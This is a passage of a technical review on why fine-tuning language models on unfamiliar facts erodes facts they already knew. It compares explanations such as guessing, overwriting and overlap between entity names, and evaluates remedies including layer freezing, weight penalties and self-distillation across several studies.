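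Masip and colleagues tried a related test on a vision transformer that had learned five pairs of image classes one after another. They distinguish features that later layers no longer read correctly from features that have become too weak or too mixed with others to read well. Adjusting the later layers should be enough to restore accuracy only in the first case. When they built new output classifiers to match the changed features, accuracy returned for the first pair of classes but hardly improved for the others, which suggests that most of the features had faded. The result may not carry over to facts in language models, and hidden-state drift can't distinguish the two cases there, since a fading feature can also change the direction of the hidden state that contains it.

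Palit and colleagues came closer to a test in a language model by editing the weights of OLMo 2 1B. They removed the direction that accounted for the most change in each weight matrix during fine-tuning. After 400 updates on invented people, removing this direction raised recall of old facts from 38% to 70%. Recall had been 87% before fine-tuning. After training on real products, the same edit raised recall from 55% to 79%. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

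The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, from 90% to 40% for people and from 100% to 66% for products. When ordinary training on products first reached 66% recall of the new facts, the model recalled 72% of the old ones, compared with 79% for the edited model, so the edit did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from a change that many facts share, which is hard to explain if training overwrites each association separately. But the edit affects every layer, so we can't tell from it whether the keys or the later associations caused the loss.

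In their small memory model, Palit and colleagues separated the two more cleanly by freezing the final layer, which converts hidden states into answers. After the early collapse, accuracy on old facts recovered to 61% with that layer frozen and 56% when training could change it. Most of the lasting loss must therefore have come from shifts in the hidden states. However, the old facts had different answers from the new ones, so training barely changed the final-layer weights for the old answers. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, old and new places share the same countries, so changes in the later layers could matter much more.

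## Tests of confidence, abstention and recovery

If interference comes from guessing or failed recall, a model that now places Milan in Greece may still store the fact that Milan is in Italy, and the right test could recover it.

### Learning to answer regardless

*Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) gives an early version of the guessing explanation. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate human demonstrations as closely as possible, and supervised fine-tuning is an example of it. Gao worries that the demonstrator may know things the model doesn't. For example, a demonstrator who knows where a town is names the country without hedging, and the model learns to answer just as firmly whether or not it knows the right country.

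Suppose (with made-up numbers) that the model gives Italy a probability of 50% for some town, Spain 30% and Greece 20%. If the demonstrators never wrote "I'm not sure", the best way to imitate them is to pick a country according to these probabilities and state it as fact. Gao puts this as

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) × P(h), summed over all possible h

where x is the answer and h is the information that the demonstrator had and the model lacks. Sampling an answer from P(x) is equivalent to making up a value for h and then answering as if it were known.

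A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so it's right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. In the example, the model's probabilities could be perfectly calibrated, but its answer is miscalibrated because it sounds certain and is wrong at least half the time. Gao adds that the reverse can also happen if the demonstrators know less than the model, because it then learns to act as if it knew less too.

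John Schulman made a related argument in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. As Kaplan and colleagues summarise it, fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every training question, so it learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer.

This is a good explanation of confident errors about facts the model never learned, but it doesn't explain interference. If the model gives Italy a probability of 99% when asked which country Milan is in, imitating a confident person still produces Italy. Always answering does no harm when the model has the right answer, so the explanation must also show how this habit stops the model from using what it has learned. For example, the model might start to rely less on the name in the question or move away from its own first answer.

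### Whether the guesses reach known facts

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how a model's guesses depend on its training data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and varied only the answers to questions unfamiliar to the original model. These answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D in one dataset and split equally between B and C in the other.

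On unfamiliar test questions, each model's answers moved towards the mix of answers it had seen for unfamiliar training questions. On familiar questions, both models gave a higher probability to the correct letter. Results were similar for trivia questions with short written answers. The model still answered most familiar questions correctly, whether the researchers trained it on the true answers to unfamiliar questions or on "I don't know".

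For known facts, this suggests that learned guesses stay largely confined to questions the model can't answer anyway. But a model's answers can be "mostly correct" despite considerable interference. In Kaplan and colleagues' test, accuracy on held-out known facts fell by 15 percentage points to 78%, which would also count as mostly correct.

The timing of the drop in accuracy is a bigger problem for the guessing explanation. According to Kang and colleagues, a model that hasn't learned the individual answers can lower its training loss by learning which answers are common among unfamiliar questions. The benefit of doing this should be greatest early in training. Yet PaLM 2-S lost accuracy late in training, when it was memorising the unknown facts and guessing would have helped less. Guessing could still be the cause if the habit takes many epochs to form or spread, but nothing in the argument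 for this explanation suggests such a delay.

The early collapse that Palit and colleagues found looks more like guessing. Before their small transformer had learned many of the individual new facts, its answers about old ones shifted towards the range of new answers. This resembles what Kang and colleagues describe, except that it affected known facts. This may be because Palit and colleagues' training data contained no known facts, so nothing taught the model to limit the shift to new names. Kang and colleagues' data also included familiar questions with correct answers.

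Guessing may not fully explain even an early collapse. When its performance was lowest, Zucchet and colleagues' transformer gave some wrong answers with high confidence, which fits a push towards particular wrong answers better than a return to guessing.

### Damage to relations absent from training

Gekhman and colleagues based their case for guessing largely on the damage to relations missing from the training data, but shared parameters could produce the same result. Questions about places and questions about company founders pass through the same layers, so an update for one can disturb the other even if the facts are unrelated. Palit and colleagues showed that this can happen on a large scale in OLMo 2 1B, where a single direction in each weight matrix accounted for much of the loss of old facts. One would also expect a smaller loss on unseen relations if they share only some of the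 affected parameters with the trained ones.

The model's wrong answers on the unseen relations might show whether it has shifted towards the training answers. Naming a country in reply to "Who founded this company?" would suggest such a shift. Plausible but wrong founders would be harder to interpret, because either a guess or a damaged association could produce them. Gekhman and colleagues report only accuracy on these questions. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with random identifiers counts against a fully general habit, since training on a million unknown facts of that kind lowered the model's score by at most 4 percentage points.

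### Training the model to say "I don't know"

If training on ungrounded answers causes the harm, training the model to abstain should reduce it. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by replacing the answer to every unknown question in their half-known, half-unknown dataset with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions at early stopping and 55.6% at convergence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 61.8% at both points.

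These accuracies aren't comparable with those of a model that answers everything, because the model that abstains can skip the hard questions. Multiplying accuracy by the share answered gives correct answers as a percentage of all questions:

early stopping: 0.618 × 58.7% ≈ 36.3%

convergence: 0.618 × 55.6% ≈ 34.4%

The table puts both models on this footing. All figures are percentages of the whole test set.

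| Training answer for unknown facts | Stage | Correct | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| True answer | Convergence | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | Convergence | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

Relabelling reduced the late decline in correct answers from 4.2 pp to 1.9 pp, but it also lowered the share of correct answers by 6.7 pp at early stopping and 4.4 pp at convergence. The model gave far fewer wrong answers, avoiding about nine at convergence for every correct answer it lost. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

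Some of the unanswered questions were about facts the original model knew. Only 33.0% of the test questions were Unknown. Even if the model declined all of these, it also declined known questions making up at least 8.3% of the test set at early stopping and 11.4% at convergence, which is at least 12% and 17% of the known questions. Many of these may have been WeaklyKnown questions, which the model would seldom have answered correctly, so this doesn't show that it stopped answering questions it knew well.

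The extra abstentions during late training weren't well targeted either. Accuracy on the questions the model still answered stayed at 61.8%, but it would have risen if the model had mainly stopped answering questions it would have got wrong. The answers it stopped giving must therefore have been, on balance, about as accurate as the ones it kept.

The result is compatible with both guessing and overwriting, because relabelling removes the new facts along with the reward for ungrounded answers. A model that never learns that Bergadena is in Greece can't wrongly extend that association to Milan. A sharper test would keep all the new facts in the training data and add other unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" as the answer. If guessing causes the loss, these additions should protect old facts even though the model still learns the new ones.

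The labels also have to match what the model knows. In their trivia experiments, Kang and colleagues trained one model on the same number of "I don't know" answers but assigned them without regard to familiarity. That model's tendency to abstain didn't depend on how familiar a question was. A developer therefore has to sort the facts accurately before relabelling them. If a fact the model knows is mislabelled Unknown, training teaches the model to deny knowing it, which is the reverse mismatch that Gao described.

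Gao suggested that reinforcement learning could improve calibration, because an overconfident model earns less reward. Kang and colleagues tried this with a reward of +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If p is the chance of being right, answering pays when

2p − 3(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.6

When abstaining also lost the model 3 points, it had no advantage over guessing, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. With the first set of rewards, the model increasingly abstained on them. With both sets, it still favoured the correct answer on familiar questions. The experiment doesn't measure whether either set prevents the model from losing facts it already knew.

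### Answering from the type of question

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, supply a step missing from Gao's argument by proposing that training on little-known facts teaches the model to ignore the subject of a question and answer from the type of question alone. For example, when asked for a person's occupation, the model might say "actor" because that is a common occupation, even if it has stored the right one.

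They first simulated this with a small artificial language in which each subject, relation and answer was a single token. During pre-training, some subjects appeared much more often than others. During fine-tuning, the model learned to answer the same kinds of question in a new format. Fine-tuning on the most frequent subjects gave about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning on the least frequent ones. The gap was larger when the frequencies differed more, and it shrank with longer pre-training.

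All the facts in the simulation, including the ones in the fine-tuning data, had appeared in pre-training. The two fine-tuned models differed even when the original model could recall every fact in the old format. The simulation therefore shows that fine-tuning can leave a model unable to use facts it has stored, but it doesn't show interference from new facts.

The theory behind it uses a transformer with one attention layer. If A is the share of attention that goes to the subject, the rest goes to the question type, and

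score of an answer = A × (support from the subject) + (1 − A) × (support from the question type)

Ghosal and colleagues call the subject's support for the right answer the salience of the fact. As a made-up example that ignores any other support, suppose the fact that someone is a painter has a salience of 2, and the question type supports "actor" with a strength of 2. When A is 0.6, "painter" scores 1.2 and "actor" scores 0.8. When A drops to 0.4, the scores swap and the model answers "actor", although the link between the name and "painter" is as strong as before. If the salience were 6, the model would still answer "painter" at this lower A, because "painter" would score 2.4 and "actor" 1.2.

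Training changes A according to which token was more useful:

change in attention to the subject ∝ relevance of the subject − relevance of the question type

A token is more relevant when its support for the possible answers more closely matches the correction that training is making. An obscure actor's name does little to support "actor", while the question type may support it well, so training moves attention towards the question type. Every question about an occupation contains the same question-type token, so the shift affects the model's answers about everyone's occupation. Training on well-known facts moves attention towards the subjects instead, because they are more relevant.

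To test the idea on a real model, Ghosal and colleagues built two fine-tuning sets from PopQA, a question dataset whose subjects vary in popularity. One set used the more popular subjects and the other used the less popular ones. Both sets asked about countries, sports and occupations, and the answer was always the USA, soccer or actor. All test questions had other answers, so a model that had only learned to say "actor" would get them wrong.

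Accuracy was 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on unpopular ones. The Llama-7B model trained on popular subjects also attended more to the subject of the question. The two models were about equally accurate on the most popular fifth of the test questions but differed on less popular ones, as the theory predicts for less salient facts.

Both datasets improved accuracy over the original model, which scored only 20.1% without fine-tuning. The 7.1 pp gap is therefore hard to interpret, because training on unpopular subjects may have done harm or may just have helped less. The same problem affects the broader comparisons on PopQA and EntityQuestions, where training on the less popular half gave accuracies about 6 pp and 4 pp lower.

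A comparison on MMLU history questions comes closer to having a control trained only on known facts. Llama-7B scored 58.8% after training on the whole dataset and 61.4% after training on only the more familiar part. Including the less familiar questions evidently did some harm, even though the researchers tuned the stopping point and learning rate separately for each dataset.

Later evidence on attention is mixed. Dang and colleagues also found weaker attention to names when more facts were unknown, but they improved accuracy on real facts without restoring that attention. Palit and colleagues found that changes in which tokens the model attends to explained very little of the early shift. Weaker attention may often accompany the loss without being its main cause.

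Kaplan and colleagues' results with identifiers are also difficult for the one-layer theory to explain. Their questions had the same wording whatever the place was called, so under the theory, training on either kind of name should have moved attention away from the subject for all places. Instead, the loss depended heavily on the names. A large transformer could learn to attend less only to names that look like ordinary places, but the one-layer theory can't make this distinction because it treats all subjects as equally different from each other.

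### Facts that fail in one wording and return in another

Success in a recovery test shows that at least part of a fact was still stored, but failure is much weaker evidence that the fact is gone, because the test may have used the wrong method to retrieve it.

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) give an example of a fact that a model has stored but can't produce. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. The first copy's training data gave each fact only as a statement, such as "The capital of A is B". The second copy's data gave each fact in five forms, including a question and an instruction. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

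Both copies completed the statements about new capitals correctly more than 99% of the time. But when the request had the form "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen before, the first copy got none right and the second got 97.7%. Training the first copy on the new facts for four times as long made no difference. Replacing the colon at the end of the request with "is" raised its accuracy from 0% to 94.8%, so the first copy must have had nearly all the answers stored.

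The researchers traced the failure to the hidden state just before the answer, which they call the context state. Replacing this state in a failing request with the one from a successful statement raised accuracy to 96.3%. A state taken from a statement about a different country worked almost as well, at 95.1%, and so did one from a statement about a currency. Replacing the state at the country's name had no effect. The reverse swap cut accuracy on successful statements from 99.7% to 2.3%.

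A single direction, calculated from the difference between prompts ending in "is" and prompts ending in a colon, accounted for much of the effect. Adding this direction to the context state raised accuracy to 92.1%. Since the direction contained no information about capitals, it can't have supplied the answers.

These experiments tested facts that the model had just learned, rather than old facts that it had lost. They show that testing with a single wording can mislead, because a model can score 0% even when it has stored almost all the facts. But they don't suggest that interference works the same way. In Jang and colleagues' study, one form of request failed for nearly all the facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, the model still answered 78% of the held-out questions correctly, and these had the same form as the ones it got wrong. If failed recall explains why the model forgets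 Milan but remembers another city, the problem is probably in how it handles the name rather than the form of the question.

The effect was also weaker in Qwen 2.5-1.5B, the model used in several of the interference experiments. It got 60.3% of the new capitals right with the unfamiliar wording and 99.8% when the wording ended in "is".

Other research, including *Inside-Out*, has found hidden knowledge in models that hadn't just learned new facts. Calderon and colleagues argue that recall is the main bottleneck for factual accuracy, and Kaplan and colleagues cite their study as evidence that reasoning before answering can sometimes recover hidden knowledge. These findings make recovery after interference plausible too, but facts that a model could never produce may differ from facts it used to produce every time.

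### Recovering facts lost to new learning

Three of the studies with invented people concern facts that models lost while learning new ones. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, performance partly recovered with further training, even without replay. In the other two, researchers tried to restore the lost facts. The table compares these results with those from studies of hidden knowledge.

| Study | What the model couldn't answer | Test | Result | Had learning new facts caused the failure? |
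|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | New capitals, in unfamiliar wording | End the request with "is" | 0% → 94.8% | No |
| *Inside-Out* | Facts it never produced in 1,000 attempts | Classifier on internal activations | Right answer ranked first for 9% of all questions | No |
| Dang and colleagues | Old facts about invented people | Finish training on known facts about other people | Close to a model trained only on known facts | Yes |
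| Palit and colleagues, small transformer | Old facts at the low point | Remove the shared change from the output scores | 53% → 99% | Yes |
| Palit and colleagues, OLMo 2 1B | Old real facts, after training on invented people | Remove one direction of change from each weight matrix | 38% → 70% | Yes |

Dang and colleagues' model can't have relearned its old answers in the final stage of training. But part of the improvement could come from practice with the question format, since the model had been fine-tuned only on unknown facts until then.

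Palit and colleagues' edits need more careful interpretation because they use information from the model as it was before fine-tuning. Undoing the whole weight change would bring back every old fact without showing what the fine-tuned model had stored. Their OLMo result is informative because a very limited edit restored 32 of the 49 percentage points that the model had lost.

The remaining 17 percentage points may represent erased facts, or facts that a different edit would recover. The training data in these experiments also contained no known facts. The shared change that Palit and colleagues removed may matter much less in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, where the training data included known facts.

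### Testing ordinary question answering

A direct test on real facts would start with those that a model answered correctly under every prompt before fine-tuning but incorrectly afterwards. The simplest check is to sort the facts again after fine-tuning, as Pletenev and colleagues did. If a fact falls from HighlyKnown to MaybeKnown, the model still answers correctly under some prompts, so it can't have lost the fact completely. If a fact falls to Unknown, it might still be recoverable with a probe, by having the model reason before it answers, or by briefly retraining the model on other known facts.

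Repeated sampling can also make lost facts appear to return by luck. If a model chose at random from 200 countries, the probability of at least one correct answer in 160 samples would be

1 − (199/200)¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

More than half of the facts would then seem at least WeaklyKnown, even if the model had kept nothing about them. Real samples at a low temperature are less varied, but the risk remains for any question with few possible answers. Researchers should therefore run the same tests on facts that the model never knew and count only the difference as recovery. Brief retraining needs this comparison too, because practice at naming countries could improve the model's guesses as well as its recall.

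## What preventing the loss reveals about its cause

A remedy for interference can also test its cause, because blocking a process that isn't responsible should not prevent the knowledge loss. Early stopping and filtering out unknown facts are weak tests, since both work by keeping the model from learning the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues tried several other remedies on Qwen 2.5-1.5B, using the same real facts as in their main experiment.

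### Training only part of the network

Researchers can freeze part of a network, keeping its weights fixed while they train the rest. Each attention layer in Qwen has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices set how much attention each earlier token gets, the value matrix selects the information to pass on, and the output matrix adds that information to the hidden state. Each feed-forward layer has three weight matrices. The gate and up matrices determine how strongly the layer's neurons respond to a hidden state, and the down matrix converts their responses into a change to that state.

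The table gives final accuracy in percent, ordered by how many of the new facts the model learned.

| Weights trained | New facts | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, value only | 0.5 | 92.0 | 90.1 |
| Attention, query only | 0.6 | 91.2 | 90.1 |
| Attention, output only | 0.6 | 94.1 | 92.5 |
| Attention, key only | 0.6 | 94.4 | 92.7 |
| All attention | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
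| Feed-forward, down only | 8.6 | 95.6 | 91.8 |
| Feed-forward, gate and up | 24.2 | 97.7 | 88.3 |
| All feed-forward | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Everything | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Everything, known-only control | none | 99.9 | 95.8 |

When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned almost none of the new facts and kept nearly all of the old ones. Training only the feed-forward layers reproduced the full loss, so the loss doesn't require any change to the attention weights. This counts against the simplest version of Dang and colleagues' explanation, in which the model learns to attend less to the name, but doesn't rule it out. The attention layers act on hidden states that the feed-forward layers have changed, so the model can end up attending to different tokens even with its attention weights frozen.

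The attention-only run is also some evidence against the guessing explanation. That model trained on the same unknown questions as the others, and the training loss penalized it whenever it failed to give their answers. It learned the question format, so it could learn new behaviour. If practice at answering unfamiliar questions were enough to create a harmful habit, this model should have developed one. Yet its accuracy on held-out facts was only 2.7 pp below that of the known-only control, and even that gap may have another cause, since the attention-only model also did worse on the known facts it trained on. The guessing explanation could still be right if the habit has to be stored in the feed-forward layers, but we would then need to explain why it has to be stored there.

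### Whether more learning always means more loss

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out facts falls steadily as the model learns more new facts, whichever weights they train. This holds for the five runs from training all attention weights to training all the model's weights, where accuracy falls from 93.1% to 91.8%, 88.3%, 78.2% and 78.0%. Up to the run that trained all feed-forward weights, each further 10 percentage points of new facts learned came with a loss of 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points on old ones.

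The link between learning new facts and losing accuracy on held-out ones doesn't hold among the runs that learned almost nothing. All five attention runs learned 1% of the new facts or less, but their accuracy on held-out facts ranged from 90.1% to 93.1%. Two of them did worse than the down-only run, which learned at least 14 times as many new facts. The differences among the five follow their accuracy on the known training facts, which was also lowest in the query and value runs. These two models probably learned the task less well, in which case their lower scores aren't caused by interference.

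The rule about which layers to freeze is less general than the rule about how much the model learns. Updating the whole attention block protected known facts in the small model, but not in Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In those models, Kaplan and colleagues restored the protection only by training a single attention matrix, such as the key, value or output matrix, and freezing everything else. They don't give accuracies for these runs. Their explanation is that the full attention block in the larger models can take in enough new facts to cause forgetting, which seems plausible given how many more weights it has. The success of attention-only training in the small model therefore doesn't show that facts are stored only in feed-forward layers.

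Like early stopping, freezing cannot distinguish between the remaining explanations, overwriting and a lack of storage room, because both predict little loss of existing knowledge when the model learns little. To tell them apart, researchers need a remedy that lets the model learn the new facts.

### Self-distillation

Self-distillation is fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the output probabilities of an earlier frozen copy of the same model. Kaplan and colleagues adapted it from a method that Li and Hoiem published in 2016. It works as follows:

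1. Fine-tune the model for one epoch on known facts only, so that it learns the question format.
2. Save a copy and freeze it. This copy is the teacher, and the model that goes on training is the student.
3. Run both models on each batch of the full training set, with known and unknown facts together, and compare their probabilities for the next token at every position.
4. Add the difference to the ordinary training loss and update only the student.

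The loss is

total loss = task loss + λ × distillation loss

distillation loss = τ² × average over tokens of KL(teacher ‖ student)

Here λ is the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × log(p(y) / q(y)), summed over all tokens y

It is zero when the two sets match and large when the student gives a low probability to a token that the teacher considered likely. Both models divide their scores by the temperature τ before converting them into probabilities. The main run used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5, and this low temperature makes likely tokens count for more.

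It may seem odd that a model can learn new answers while paying a penalty for changing its answers. A simplified case shows how. Suppose each answer is one token, λ and τ are both 1, and training can set the probabilities for each question separately. The total loss is then lowest when

student's probability of y = (N(y) + teacher's probability of y) / 2

where N(y) is 1 for the new answer and 0 for every other answer. If the teacher gives Italy a probability of 0.9 for Bergadena and Greece 0.1, the student ends up with 0.45 for Italy and 0.55 for Greece. The new answer always gets at least half of the probability, so greedy decoding returns it. With τ = 0.5, Greece would get about 0.63. Ordinary fine-tuning would keep pushing Greece towards 1.

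In the actual experiment, the student learned nearly as many new facts as an ordinarily fine-tuned model (93.4% compared with 94.6%), and its accuracy on held-out known facts was 90.8% instead of 78.0%. Measured from the peak early in training, the drop in accuracy on known facts shrank from 15 percentage points to about 2. Measured against the known-only control, it shrank from about 18 points to 5, a reduction of a little over 70%.

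Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the gap remaining in the larger models comes from adapting to the question format, not from the new facts. But the known-only control adapted to the same format, so this adaptation is unlikely to explain a gap measured against that control, and some interference probably remains.

Self-distillation helped even more with MaybeKnown facts. Accuracy on them ended at about 58%, compared with 43% after ordinary fine-tuning and 60% in the control. Self-distillation made no difference for WeaklyKnown facts, which the model rarely got right in the first place.

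When the teacher was the original model, before any fine-tuning, the student learned the new facts more slowly, and its held-out accuracy was lower than with any other teacher tested. That teacher hadn't learned the question format, so the penalty worked against learning the task. Among teachers saved after the first epoch, later ones protected old facts less. With the penalty weight λ at 0.1 or 0.5, the student learned quickly but lost more old facts. At 1.5, it kept more of them but needed many more epochs to learn the new ones.

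### Penalties on the weights

Self-distillation might work simply because it changes the model's weights less. If so, other ways of limiting weight changes should work as well. Kaplan and colleagues tried four.

- Weight decay shrinks all the weights towards zero during training.
- A pull towards earlier weights adds λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ is the current set of weights and θ₀ is a snapshot from early in training. They chose λ so that this penalty had gradients of about the same size as those from self-distillation.
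- Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, also pulls weights towards their earlier values, but it pulls hardest on the weights that matter most for old knowledge.
- Low-rank adapters (LoRA) leave the original weight matrices frozen and add a correction to each one. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their width, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can take.

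The penalty in elastic weight consolidation is usually written as

penalty = (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)², summed over all weights i

where θᵢ* is the earlier value of weight i and Fᵢ is its Fisher information. To estimate Fᵢ, researchers take the gradient of the log-probability of each old answer with respect to that weight, square it and average over the old data. A weight with a high Fᵢ is one whose movement would strongly affect the old answers. Ideally the old data would be the pre-training data, but that isn't available, so Kaplan and colleagues used a sample of the known training facts instead.

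The table gives each method's final accuracy in percent with its best setting.

| Method | New facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Weight decay | 90.9 | 80.4 |
| Pull towards earlier weights | 94.9 | 80.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8 | 82.6 |
| Low-rank adapters, rank 64 | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |

The best weight-based method recovered 5.4 pp of the loss, while self-distillation recovered 12.8 pp. Tightening the restrictions on weight changes didn't close the gap. LoRA at rank 16 lets the weights change in fewer directions than rank 64 does, but it kept slightly fewer old facts (81.4%). The strongest weight decay stopped the model from learning at all.

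A much stronger version of elastic weight consolidation raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts. A straight line between two of the freezing runs, the gate-and-up run and the run with all feed-forward weights, gives a rough estimate of how many old facts a model would keep at a given level of new learning. At 44% of the new facts, the estimate is about 85%, so the strong penalty was barely better than freezing enough weights to reduce learning to a similar level. At 93% of the new facts, the estimate is about 78%, and self-distillation was more than 12 percentage points above it.

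Pulling the weights towards their earlier values is a useful control because, like self-distillation, it ties the model to a snapshot from early in training. It did not prevent the loss, so self-distillation is unlikely to work just by preserving a good starting point or by adding gradients of a certain size. In the experiment with 10,000 realistic invented places, this method again left a loss of about 10 percentage points, as large as after ordinary fine-tuning.

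The associative-memory model explains the difference by treating interference as an unwanted change in answer scores. An output penalty limits that change directly, while a penalty on the size of a weight change ignores which old names the change affects. But other explanations also allow a small weight change to have a large effect on answers. Restricting weight changes in the right directions might still succeed where a general restriction fails, since Palit and colleagues restored much of OLMo's lost recall by removing one direction of change from each weight matrix. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) proposes a similar restriction for individual parameters, freezing those that conflict with retention.

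### Which outputs the penalty has to cover

Using the 10,000 realistic invented places, Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the penalty has to cover all of Qwen's roughly 152,000 tokens. In one run, the penalty covered only the 76 tokens to which the teacher gave the highest probability at each position. These tokens are 0.05% of the vocabulary but received 91% to 92% of the teacher's probability. In another run, the penalty covered 76 tokens drawn at random.

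When the penalty covered only the likeliest tokens, the loss on held-out facts was about 3 percentage points, and the model learned the new facts as quickly as with the full penalty. When it covered the same number of random tokens, the loss was about 10 percentage points, the same as with no penalty. The protection therefore depends on the penalty covering plausible answers.

The random tokens were a very weak form of protection, though. If about 200 of the 152,000 tokens can begin a country's name, a random set of 76 contains 0.1 of them on average, and about nine sets in ten contain none. The test therefore shows that constraining irrelevant tokens is useless, but it doesn't show how constraining relevant ones could help. The penalty could preserve the balance between competing countries, as Kaplan and colleagues' account implies, or it could keep the model from putting too much probability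 on the new answer. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training without a teacher on softened answers, for example with 63% of the probability on Greece and the rest spread evenly over other countries. This would limit the model's confidence without preserving the probabilities the teacher gives to the alternatives.

### Overlap, storage room or guessing

Self-distillation provides strong evidence that ordinary fine-tuning didn't lose the old facts for lack of storage room. It left the same network, with the same number of weights, with 93.4% of the new facts and 90.8% of the held-out old ones, so there was evidently room for both.

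The evidence for overlap between entities is less direct. With self-distillation on realistic names, hidden-state drift stayed near 5%, as it had with random identifiers, instead of rising to 11%. Similarities between known places also changed less, by about 0.02 on average instead of 0.07, and known places no longer moved away from the invented ones. Kaplan and colleagues take this as a sign that the penalty removes the interference caused by overlapping names.

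That reading is reasonable, but a penalty on outputs would probably reduce drift whatever caused the loss. The model computes its outputs from its hidden states, so holding the outputs steady discourages large changes to those states.

A learned habit of guessing is harder to rule out. The teacher predates any training on unknown facts, so it can't have learned the habit from them. On an unfamiliar question, it may spread its probability over several countries, and the penalty discourages the student from becoming more certain than that. The remedy might therefore work even if guessing were the whole problem. The result with the most likely tokens also fits this explanation, because a model that guesses a country chooses among plausible ones.

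The remedy therefore supports overlap mainly when combined with the experiments on names, where the same amount of practice at answering unknown questions did far more harm when the names looked real. A more selective penalty could test the cause separately. Researchers could teach the model about invented places but apply the penalty only to questions about something unrelated, such as the language of a book. If the damage comes from a general habit of guessing, suppressing that habit on the unrelated questions should also protect facts about places, whereas most of the damage should remain if it comes from similar place names.

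Self-distillation does not help determine whether the lost facts are erased or only inaccessible, because it would preserve both the stored facts and the model's ability to retrieve them.

### Related results on output change

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting. It compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which training reinforces the model's own successful answers. Across both methods, the best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model on the new task.

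Much of their evidence comes from a small network trained to classify images of digits and clothing. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Curves based on the size of the weight changes accounted for 34% to 58%, and those based on changes in internal activations for 52% to 55%. In language models trained on maths, science questions and tool use, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

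In the digit task, the model only had to indicate whether a digit was odd or even, so many different outputs counted as correct. The researchers could therefore calculate which correct training labels required the least change from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the size of the output change matters more than the training method.

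These findings are consistent with the failure of the weight penalties, and they give reason for caution about explaining the loss by hidden-state drift. But output change on the new questions can't fully explain interference between facts. Learning random countries for a million invented places requires a large change in answers whatever the places are called, yet realistic names did far more damage than identifiers. The damage must therefore also depend on which old facts are close to the new ones. Shenfeld and colleagues leave the mechanism open and list interference between representations and limited capacity among the possibilities.

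*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, uses "self-distillation" for a different method. The student writes its own answer to each question, and training moves its probabilities towards those of a teacher, which is a version of the same model with a correct example in its prompt. The team taught Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct about natural disasters in 2025, which were too recent for its original training data. The model answered 89% of questions about them fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that depended on the new facts only indirectly, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning.

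The study confirms that a model can learn facts well from a teacher's probabilities, but it measures forgetting only in separate experiments on skills, using general benchmarks. It also found that a frozen copy of the original model was a worse teacher than a running average of the student's recent weights. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the success of the frozen teacher in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, because their teacher only has to preserve old answers, while the teacher in this study has to supply new ones.

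*MixSD* (2026) instead attributes forgetting to training text that the model would have been unlikely to write itself, and builds the training answers partly from the original model's own output. This reportedly balanced learning and retention better than ordinary fine-tuning or earlier forms of self-distillation. An unfamiliar style may well do harm when answers are long, but it can't account for much of the loss with invented places, because answers made of random characters, which the original model would almost never have produced, did hardly more damage than answers naming real countries.

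Output penalties don't always work. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a KL penalty did not reliably protect earlier abilities when Qwen3-8B learned financial and scientific question answering. A weak penalty left forgetting essentially unchanged, and a stronger one could reduce learning without restoring those abilities. Limiting weight changes to certain directions protected them more consistently. The penalty differed from Kaplan and colleagues' in ways that could matter. Its weight was at most 0.1 instead of 1, it measured the divergence in the opposite direction, and its teacher was the original model, which was the least successful teacher in the experiment with facts.

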